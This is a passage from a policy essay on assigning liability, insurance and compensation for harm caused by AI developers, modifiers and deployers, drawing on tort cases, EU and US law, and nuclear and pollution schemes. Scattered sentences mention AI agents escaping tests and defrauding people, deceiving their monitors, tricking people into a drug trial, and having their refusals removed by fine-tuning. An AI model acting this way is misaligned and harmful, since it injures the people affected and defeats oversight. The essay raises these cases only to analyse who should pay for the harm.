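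Negligence law can require more than an industry's usual practice, however. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the US government's framework for managing AI risks, already carry some legal weight. A developer that ignored a cheap and well-known test could lose in court even if its competitors ignored it too. However, the court did not consider whether the tug should have sailed at all.

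Strict liability has the opposite weakness, because it can stop a worthwhile deployment when some of the benefits go to outsiders. Suppose a deployment would earn the deployer $10 million, bring other people $15 million and cause $20 million of expected damage. A deployer who had to pay for the damage would abandon the project, even though it would leave everyone together $5 million better off. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes paying for such benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. That would work if governments could identify the useful projects, which is about as hard as identifying the dangerous ones.

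### When several parties are at fault

Suppose a jury in the heating case awards the visitor $5 million and finds the modifier 60% responsible, the housing company 30% and the developer 10%. The modifier has only $500,000. If each party owes just its own share, the visitor collects $2.5 million. Under joint liability, the visitor can demand the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. If the visitor sued only the developer, the developer would pay $5 million and recover at most $2 million from the others, so it would bear at least $3 million of the damages despite being only 10% responsible.

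Joint liability protects victims, and it gives a wealthy party a reason to choose its partners carefully. It also draws lawsuits towards whoever has the most money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be by far the easiest target for an American victim, however small its part in the harm. Anthropic could refuse to serve a customer like Manus, but the publisher of an open-weight model would face the same lawsuit without that option.

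### When nobody can tell which deployer did it

Some victims know that one of several deployers harmed them but not which one. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction, and one of them hit a companion. California's Supreme Court held both responsible unless one could prove that the shot was not his. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered claims by women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. Many companies had sold the drug, and the daughters could rarely find out which one had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them collect from each company according to its share of the market.

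Market shares are a poor basis for dividing liability for harm caused by AI models. The pills in the market-share liability cases came from one formula, but two derivatives of the same model can differ greatly in danger. Download counts are an unreliable substitute for market shares, and many of those who modify models are anonymous.

Market-share liability also weakens the incentive to take care, as in the 100-deployer example. If a company with a tenth of the market halves the harm from its own product, it prevents 5% of the total damage, but its liability falls by only 0.5% of that total.

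In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed a solution for pollution such as farm runoff, which inspectors can measure in a river but cannot trace to a particular farm. Every polluter's charge would depend on total pollution. Each would pay the full damage caused by every unit above a target and receive the same amount for every unit below it.

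Suppose the agents of ten companies send bug reports to a volunteer project, which can count the worthless reports but can't tell which company's agents sent them. Each company's agents send 150 worthless reports a year, and each one wastes $200 of the volunteers' time. A $5,000 filter would cut a company's number to 50. If the ten companies split the damage equally, a filter would save its buyer only $2,000, so nobody would buy one. Under Segerson's charge, it would save the buyer the full $20,000. With a target of 500 reports, all ten companies would buy the filter, the total would fall to 500, and nobody would owe anything.

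If one company refuses to use filters, the total is 600 and each of the ten companies owes $20,000, including the nine with filters. Together they pay $200,000 for $20,000 of damage. Companies would also pay for chance increases and for reports from outsiders' agents, and some would leave to avoid the risk. The charge could work for a small group whose members a host or platform can identify and bill, but not for everyone who has downloaded a model. Applying it to AI relies on an analogy with water pollution.

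### A developer and a specialist who both work on safety

When two parties improve the same model in turn, a rule that applies to one also changes what the other does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this as a game between a developer who builds a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use.

A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the developer, the specialist, or both. The two then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model to a safety level *b*₀, and the specialist raises it to *b*₁. Buyers pay more for a safer product. If the developer's share of the revenue is δ, its pay-off is δ*rb*₁ − *c*₀*b*₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)*rb*₁ − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)², where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety is for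 the developer and the specialist respectively. If either walks away, both get nothing.

The table shows what these formulas imply when *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the two split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's pay-off | Specialist's pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
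| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist lowers the product's safety slightly, from the 0.50 it would reach without one. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever it starts with, so the developer stops spending on safety. The specialist does all the safety work and barely makes a profit. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and near the bottom of that range safety falls by about a quarter.

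Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum backfires in this way whenever both parties get part of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the developer takes a larger share. If the two can renegotiate the split after the 0.49 rule, the developer gets about 88% of the revenue and invests again, but safety stays at 0.49 and the specialist makes no profit.

A minimum at or above the level the two would reach without it cannot lower safety. In the table, a strict rule for the specialist alone doubles safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. With strict rules for both, safety doubles and each earns more than with no rule. Each gains from the other's spending on safety, and both would like to promise more, but the specialist moves last and would break its promise unless a rule made it binding. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which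 the parties choose performance as well as safety, and again found that some weak rules for the specialist lowered safety.

The model concerns safety standards, but a negligence rule is similar because a modifier who takes the required care owes nothing. By analogy, a lenient duty of care that applies only to modifiers might lead developers to do less about safety. The analogy is loose because the model has no outside victims and its specialists are firms that obey the rule, whereas real modifiers can be hobbyists who have never heard of it. Specialists in the model also cannot make the product less safe, but real fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken an AI model's refusals. That risk is a reason to put a firm duty on modifiers as well as developers.

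### Rules that reward openness

Some laws favour developers who publish their models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study how such an exemption affects what developers release. They score openness from 0, for no release, to 1, for a model with every component public and no limits on use. A regulator sets the score at which a model counts as open, and a developer whose model scores lower pays a penalty representing the cost of the duties. More openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist and improves the developer's reputation, but it reduces the developer's subscription revenue.

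Without any rule, developers in the economic model keep strong AI models closed and release weaker ones more openly, because a weak model needs specialists' improvements to earn much. Google fits this pattern, publishing smaller models alongside its strong closed ones. How well a rule works also depends on the AI model's starting performance. Suppose the developer and the specialist would split a closed model's revenue equally, hosting costs 10% of revenue, full openness brings the developer a reputation worth 20% of revenue, and the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5. For a model with a starting performance of 0.1, a penalty of about a fifth of the developer's profit is enough to make it comply. For a model ten times as strong, complying would lose money, so no penalty leads the developer to open it, and a very large one makes the developer withdraw it.

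An exemption from liability for open models would therefore probably change decisions about weaker models most. It might be a reasonable way to encourage sharing, since weaker models carry less risk. Qiu and colleagues' model does not include accidents or misuse, so it cannot show how much openness a regulator should want.

### Strict liability and punitive damages for developers

Weil wants American courts to treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, and people who do them must pay for the foreseeable harm that results, however careful they were. Weil argues that following best practice may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for better methods, or to wait until it has them.

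Ordinary damages cannot deter a developer from risking a loss too large for it to pay. Weil would therefore add punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose an AI agent tricks 100 people into a drug trial and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the agent carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

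This makes the developer face the whole $2 billion only if a near miss was certain to happen. If the chance of one was 10%, the developer would expect to pay $200 million. Weil recognises that the method depends on near misses being common. Punitive damages can account for a loss 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten.

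American courts would also resist awards of this size. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional. The award in the drug trial would be 200 times the actual damages. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* suggests a law that would send part of each award to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall for victims.

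Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil accepts this objection in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and argues that punitive damages should depend on how closely the risk of the smaller harm is tied to the risk of catastrophe. A developer would then pay far more if its agent deceived its monitors than if the agent made a clumsy mistake, even if the damage were the same. A jury would find that link very hard to estimate, but Weil replies that regulators must make similar estimates with less information, since they act before anything has gone wrong.

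Weil thinks a developer that publishes its model's weights could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon. But if publishing the weights helped rivals catch up, and a leading developer then rushed out something dangerous, no court would hold the publisher liable. Weil therefore accepts that governments may need to regulate open models directly.

### Protection for developers who accept private oversight

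Ball, a policy researcher, proposes a voluntary scheme that would protect developers from most lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would set safety standards and audit its member developers once a year. Developers that passed would be protected, but they would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if their private body found that they had broken its standards. If the commission revoked a body's licence, every developer that the body had certified would lose protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax bodies.

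Ball argues that AI is a platform like the telephone or electricity. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, because a company that had to pay for every misuse of such a general service could not stay in business. Ball also doubts that courts would divide the costs well. Only about half the money from American injury lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal vaccine injury program, and judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards.

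Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power. The operator of a nuclear plant is responsible for harm that intruders cause if its security was inadequate, and they would hold AI companies responsible for misuse on the same principle. The comparison with the telephone fits hosted models poorly, since their developers already read requests and refuse some of them. It fits open-weight models better in one respect, because developers can't monitor downloaded copies, but they also can't disable those copies the way a telephone company can disconnect a line.

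Weil and Ball agree that a developer should pay if its own agent escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, so both would hold Anthropic liable for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. They disagree mainly about misuse by others. They also disagree about how existing law will work. Weil thinks most developers will escape liability under negligence law, because courts rarely ask whether an activity should have happened at all. Ball thinks any liability would become almost strict for open-weight models, because a developer could always have taken more precautions with a closed model. The outcome depends on whether courts treat publishing the weights as an activity in itself or as a careless way of carrying one out, which American courts have not settled.

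Ball's protection would leave some victims without compensation. If a fraudster uses a certified model and disappears, the victim has no claim unless the developer was grossly at fault. The plan also offers little to small modifiers. Ball suggests separate private bodies for open-weight models and for start-ups that heavily modify other companies' models, but an annual audit makes little sense for someone who fine-tunes models at home. It might work better to combine the two proposals, protecting certified developers up to some level of damage and holding them fully liable above it.

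### European law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

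Software, including AI systems used over the internet, now counts as a product, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and warnings alone do not cure a defect. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the resulting harm. A product remains under the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

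According to the European Parliament's summary, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's liability. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes an exception for damage caused by a part the modifier did not alter. Unless other safety rules define it differently, a substantial modification is a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

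Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would seem to qualify as a substantial modification. But a developer that tested for this before release, as Tse and colleagues recommend, has foreseen it, so a modifier might argue that the change was not substantial. If that argument succeeded, the developer could be worse off for having tested.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. A hobbyist who uploads a free adapter is therefore not liable under these rules, but a company that builds the adapter into its product is liable for the adapter's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers large companies that publish weights. Supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity, so a company like Alibaba, which also sells cloud services, might well fall within the rules. Some open-weight licences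 also restrict use, and models released under them may not count as free software.

The visitor in the heating case could claim from the modifier. The visitor could also claim from the developer if the original model was defective and the developer had supplied it commercially, since Conventus Law lists makers of defective components among the parties directly liable. In that case, the modifier and developer would be jointly liable. A housing company that only used the agent is not a manufacturer, so a claim against it would depend on national law.

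The directive would not cover most of the harms described so far, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used professionally, so it would not help PocketOS. It also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, so it would not cover the damage to Shambaugh's reputation or the theft of personal records by hackers. It covers psychological harm only if a doctor certifies it. Victims of these harms can still sue under national laws, but in early 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for common rules on fault in AI cases.

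The AI Act uses a very different test for modifiers. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. A modifier who does not know the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations (set by the Act) for models that pose systemic risk and 10²³ (set by the guidelines) for other general-purpose models. Someone who becomes a provider this way has a provider's legal duties only for the modification.

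Removing a model's safeguards takes nowhere near this much computing power. The test spares small firms a frontier developer's paperwork, but it measures the size of a change rather than its danger. The Product Liability Directive addresses danger, but only after someone is hurt. Neither law places many duties on people who publish dangerous modifications for free.

### American law

In the United States, liability for AI is mostly a matter of state law, which courts develop case by case. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their actions did not cause the harm or that somebody else was at fault. In the heating case, the modifier and the housing company could blame each other but not the agent.

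California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not settle the question, because neither gives victims a right to sue for damages. Court decisions are also scarce. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's suicide go ahead against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot service, and Google, which she accused of supplying part of the technology. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided how to divide responsibility between them. Ball notes that most such cases end in dismissal or settlement, which leaves later courts little precedent to follow.

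Bills in Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. A deployer that substantially modified a system would face the same liability as a developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The FRONTIER Act's auditors resemble Ball's private bodies, but the largest developers would have to hire one.

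## What happens when the damage exceeds what the deployer can pay?

A court can order a deployer to pay $20 billion, but it can collect only what the deployer owns. A deployer that cannot pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, so the threat of a lawsuit only partly deters it, even under strict liability.

Suppose each deployer in the 100-deployer example is strictly liable for its accidents but has only $1 billion that a court could collect. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year, it expects to pay $1 million a year but causes $20 million of expected damage. All 100 still deploy, including the eighty who gain only $10 million. To deter those eighty, a court would have to be able to collect more than $10 billion from each. After an accident, the victims would recover 5% of their losses.

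A deployer with little to lose also takes less care. The $1 million monitoring that halves its risk would save it only $0.5 million in expected payments, so monitoring would pay for itself only if the deployer had more than $2 billion at stake. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that limited assets can also encourage care, because victims cannot collect money that a firm has already spent on precautions. This effect is small for rare disasters, and here it lowers the effective cost of the monitoring by only about $500.

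### Which AI companies could pay?

A small software company might fail over a loss of a few million dollars, but the largest AI developers could pay far more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most insurance that any one company seems able to buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise more money from investors after the accident. Anthropic's finances have improved since then. Its annualised revenue was about $2 billion in Trout's analysis and above $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters.

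*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) considers larger disasters and reaches a gloomier conclusion. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. No AI company could pay for a disaster as costly as the pandemic.

Trout thinks other problems, such as the race for customers and the overconfidence of founders, matter more for the largest developers. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is a guess about how two people would behave, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The point is plausible for companies that could pay the $20 billion anyway, but it does not apply to small deployers that could not pay it.

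### The three layers of nuclear cover

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), private insurers made clear in the 1950s that they would not cover reactors at any price utilities could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has extended to 2065. The amounts below have applied since the start of 2024.

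| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | Private insurers, in return for the operator's premiums | $500 million per site |
| Charges after an accident | The operators of all 95 or so reactors in the scheme | Up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year |
| Anything beyond that | Congress decides after the accident | No fixed amount |

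The first two layers come to about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that. A $20 billion accident would leave nearly $4 billion for Congress to deal with. The second layer's money would arrive slowly, with only about $2.3 billion in the first year. No accident has needed it so far. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer.

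The scheme also gives the insurer and the operators reasons to prevent accidents. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Under the second layer, one operator's accident costs every other operator money. After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants, though fear of stricter regulation also gave them a reason to do so.

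CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns that AI lacks the features that make the nuclear scheme workable. The roughly one hundred reactors are at known sites under one regulator, and an accident at one does local damage. AI models run inside millions of business processes, and a defect in one model could harm thousands of companies at once. A shared charge would also need enough companies to split it. If five frontier developers had to raise as much as the second layer of nuclear coverage, each would owe more than $3 billion.

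### Compulsory insurance

Insurance lets a deployer pay in advance, in small amounts, for harm that it could not pay for afterwards. In the 100-deployer example, an insurer covering the full $20 billion would have to charge at least $20 million a year, so the premium would work like a tax of the same size. The eighty would stop deploying, and a large enough discount for monitoring would lead the other twenty to buy monitoring. The law has to require the insurance, because a firm with $1 billion has no reason to insure against losses above that amount.

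But insurance can also make deployers less careful, an effect called moral hazard. If the insurer charged every deployer $20 million regardless of its precautions, monitoring would save a deployer nothing, compared with at least $0.5 million without insurance. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this effect, for example by pricing each customer's risk, inspecting customers, refusing careless ones or requiring customers to pay part of each loss.

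Trout argues that insurers can do the most to prevent harm when a rare, very large accident would hurt outsiders. If a product mainly hurts its own buyers, a careless company loses customers even without insurers. Insurers are also likely to try harder with a few large customers than with many small ones, because a thorough inspection costs too much for a small policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention. With small policies, an insurer can sell cheap cover, wait for claims and then adjust its prices, but this doesn't work when a single loss could bankrupt it.

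Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general insurers, and mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, do especially well. Too much competition can weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent losses, because it may pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Clear, strict liability encourages prevention, since under a negligence rule an insurer may find it cheaper to hire good lawyers than to prevent accidents.

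Past experience fits these conditions fairly well. Trout cites studies in which insurance reduced oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, and others in which insurance against small, frequent pollution did little good or made things worse.

Trout therefore opposes a mandate that would make thousands of AI companies buy small policies full of exclusions. The mandate Trout favors would apply only to the few frontier developers, require at least about $2 billion of coverage, and name disasters that insurers could not exclude, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. It would also bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because that would add no outside judgment of the risk.

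Price could be a serious obstacle. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, against an expected payout of $0.3 million in the 100-deployer example. That premium would, by coincidence, keep out the eighty and admit the twenty, but it would mostly reflect the insurers' ignorance and give nobody a reason to take care. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year and drive out the twenty as well.

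Trout expects insurers to refuse any cover above about $500 million. The government would then have to persuade developers to form a mutual or force insurers to provide cover jointly. Full cover isn't feasible, because insuring all 100 deployers for $20 billion each would take $2 trillion, while all American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus.

### What insurers have done since 2025

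Insurers have mostly been withdrawing cover for AI. Many older business policies cover AI losses only because their wording does not mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by Trout's company, that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in these policies, and that insurers have not priced it.

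Standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026. CSIS cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses. CSIS also counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage because of an allegation alone. Not every insurer with permission to exclude AI losses will do so, and AIG said it had no current plans to.

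Insurers cannot easily see how their customers use AI. They also fear that many customers will claim at once, since three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and its failures affect them all at once, the expected payout is still $10 million, but each year the insurer has a 1-in-100 chance of owing $1 billion.

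Some insurance is available. OpenAI reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Specialist insurers offer up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. Trout and colleagues think coverage limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. Trout's company would benefit from that market.

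Cyber insurance followed a similar path. Insurers first excluded cyber risks and later covered them in a separate product, which took about twenty years to become mainstream. It also shows that insurers can make money without making customers safer. In 2017, insurers paid out only 32% of cyber premiums, despite two very large attacks that year. But according to CSIS, the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price, enforced security requirements weakly and may have helped to finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

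CSIS worries that companies will avoid AI if they cannot insure it. That would reduce some risks, but probably not those from the deployers who most need deterring. A company with assets to protect has reason to hold back when it loses its insurance. The anonymous operator of the MJ Rathbun agent had nothing to insure, so a lack of insurance would not have deterred them.

### Making frontier companies pay for one another

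Friedman proposes a rule similar to the second nuclear layer. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from the American guaranty funds through which insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer.

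Suppose the deployers in the 100-deployer example form such a pool, with equal shares, and each has $1 billion. If only the twenty with large gains deploy, the one that causes an accident pays $1 billion and the other nineteen pay $19 billion between them. Ignoring years with two accidents, each member expects to pay $1 million a year for its own accidents and $19 million for the others' accidents. The total equals the $20 million of expected damage from one deployment, so none of the eighty would want to join.

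The pool would therefore produce the right number of deployers, but it would not automatically make them careful. A member that spent $1 million on monitoring would still save itself only $0.5 million, but would save the other nineteen members a total of $9.5 million. Friedman expects members to require such precautions of each other through safety agreements, outside audits or a jointly owned insurer like those that large American law firms have formed. These agreements might need an exemption from antitrust law.

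The pool could fail after one accident, which would take everything its twenty members own and leave nobody able to pay for a second. Measures such as computing power also reflect a developer's size rather than how careful it is. Friedman would normally make the developer at fault spend everything it has before the others contribute, but suggests an exception for a company whose collapse might do more harm, for example because a less scrupulous rival would buy its assets. Such an exception would weaken the deterrent for the companies most likely to get it.

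Sharing losses may also do little to slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players racing to build AI that can do all human cognitive work, where a disaster would hurt both, whoever caused it. Each player faces that loss whether it deploys or waits, so the loss does not affect its decision about when to deploy. In Tan's model, liability prevents reckless deployment only if it is as large as the damage to both players combined, which is probably more than either could pay. By analogy, a developer that could not leave Friedman's pool would owe money for its rivals' accidents even if it delayed its own deployment.

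### Money set aside before an accident

Like Bornstein and Bedi's safety deposit, a bond posted before deployment removes the need to collect from the deployer after the damage is done. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) found that when Texas tightened bond requirements for oil and gas producers, some small firms with poor environmental records left the business and pollution fell.

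The cost of tying up money in a bond may deter deployers more than the risk of losing it. Suppose a deployer pays two percentage points more to borrow than it earns on the bond. A $10 billion bond, large enough for the risk of losing it to deter the eighty, would then cost $200 million a year and deter the twenty too. A $1 billion bond would cost about $21 million a year, including the expected loss from accidents, which would deter the eighty but not the twenty. But who could deploy would then depend as much on how cheaply they can borrow as on their risk, and the bond and the deployer's own $1 billion would together cover only a tenth of the damage.

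A specialist company could post the bond for a fee and would then have a reason to check the deployer, much as an insurer does. According to economic theory that Trout cites, asset requirements may work better than compulsory insurance when the deployer mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better when the deployer mainly controls how bad one would be. Bonds suit published weights badly because the copies never disappear, so the state could never safely return the money.

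An insurer or company can raise money from investors by issuing a catastrophe bond. The issuer pays interest, and if a specified disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage. Alphabet has used catastrophe bonds for earthquake cover. Trout and colleagues list them among the tools for the largest AI risks because they bring in money from outside the insurance industry.

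The payout on an earthquake bond can depend on the measured magnitude, but investors and victims could argue for years over whether AI caused a blackout or an epidemic. A bond that paid out for any sufficiently large epidemic would avoid that argument, but it would cost more because it would also cover natural ones. Neither kind of bond gives a developer much reason to take care unless investors charge careful developers less interest, but investors know even less about a developer's safety than insurers do.

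### Compulsory government cover

Some possible disasters are too large for insurers and investors to cover, even together. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests a government insurance program for them. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate the cost of various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey.

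Developers have a reason to understate the risk, so the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they earn more for answers that turn out more common than people predicted. If 30% of experts call a disaster likely and the average prediction was 20%, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. The opposite answer, given by 70% against a predicted 80%, scores about −0.13. If enough others answer honestly, each respondent does best by being honest too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

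In the 100-deployer example, the fee would have the same effect as a tax. The true chance is 1 in 1,000, and a fee based on any estimate between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 400 would keep out the eighty and admit the twenty. Experts' estimates differ by much more than that range. Friedman mentions a 2023 survey in which the median expert gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event and a tenth put it at 25% or more. The survey method rewards people for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong.

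The fee must also depend on how careful each developer is. The government once charged nuclear operators for its cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by choosing a smaller plant. Trout criticises this but recommends a fee based mainly on computing power, which could have the same fault unless the survey also judged each developer's precautions. The fees would help to pay for safety research, with public money going mostly to projects that many developers support. If the fees fell short after a disaster, taxpayers would pay the rest.

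### Small and anonymous deployers

| Cure | Small company with a known name | Anonymous deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Works for moderate harms, with little inspection | Works only if a host demands proof of cover |
| Bond | Affordable only if small | A host can hold a deposit without knowing who paid it |
| Shared liability | Too many members to watch one another | No way to bill them |
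| Catastrophe bond | Too costly to arrange | Could pay victims whoever caused the disaster |
| Government cover | Below the proposed computing threshold | Could pay victims but collect no fee |

Ordinary insurance suits a small company whose accidents are neither very rare nor enormous. In the heating case, the modifier has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a $5 million accident, so the expected damage is $500,000 a year. If the modifier has only $300,000, it expects to lose $30,000 a year without insurance, so it would not spend $40,000 on an agent that cannot touch alarms. An insurer covering the accidents could charge $500,000 without that precaution and $25,000 with it, which would make the precaution worth its $40,000. A standard condition such as "no access to alarms" would also save the insurer from inspecting each customer closely.

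Compulsory insurance works only if somebody checks for it. Massachusetts required drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and most other states followed. They can enforce the rule because cars have number plates and police can stop them. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without insurance, according to CSIS, and in 2012 Western governments used this requirement to keep most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil. A cloud company could similarly require proof of insurance before renting out enough machines to run a very large model, but this check would miss anyone running a smaller model at home.

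Deposits can make people pay for harm even when nobody can identify them, but only if the harm is small. A software project could ask for $100 with each bug report and return it if the report was made in good faith. Spammers could not avoid the charge by creating new identities. A large platform could probably handle the refunds and international payments that helped discourage Stenberg from charging a fee at curl.

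When someone untraceable causes serious harm, the remaining option is to pay the victims out of a levy on people who can be found, such as developers and hosts. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund works roughly this way, with a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. Trout notes that such funds don't make anyone more careful, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout would accept them only alongside strict regulation.

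## Why do limits and liabilities give way, and how can they be made to hold?

A levy can compensate accident victims who would otherwise get nothing. But if deployers expect public money to also cover part of what they owe, they have less reason to prevent accidents. Limits on access can weaken in the same way. A gatekeeper may threaten to cut off careless customers, then hesitate when one of them runs software for forty hospitals.

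An organisation has a soft budget constraint when there is a limit on its spending or losses but it expects someone else to cover the excess. The Hungarian economist János Kornai developed the idea around 1980 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, whose managers had little to fear from running a deficit because the state covered it. A deployer with a soft budget constraint may be able to pay for an accident, unlike a judgment-proof one, but doesn't expect to have to.

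### Why a rescue is hard to refuse

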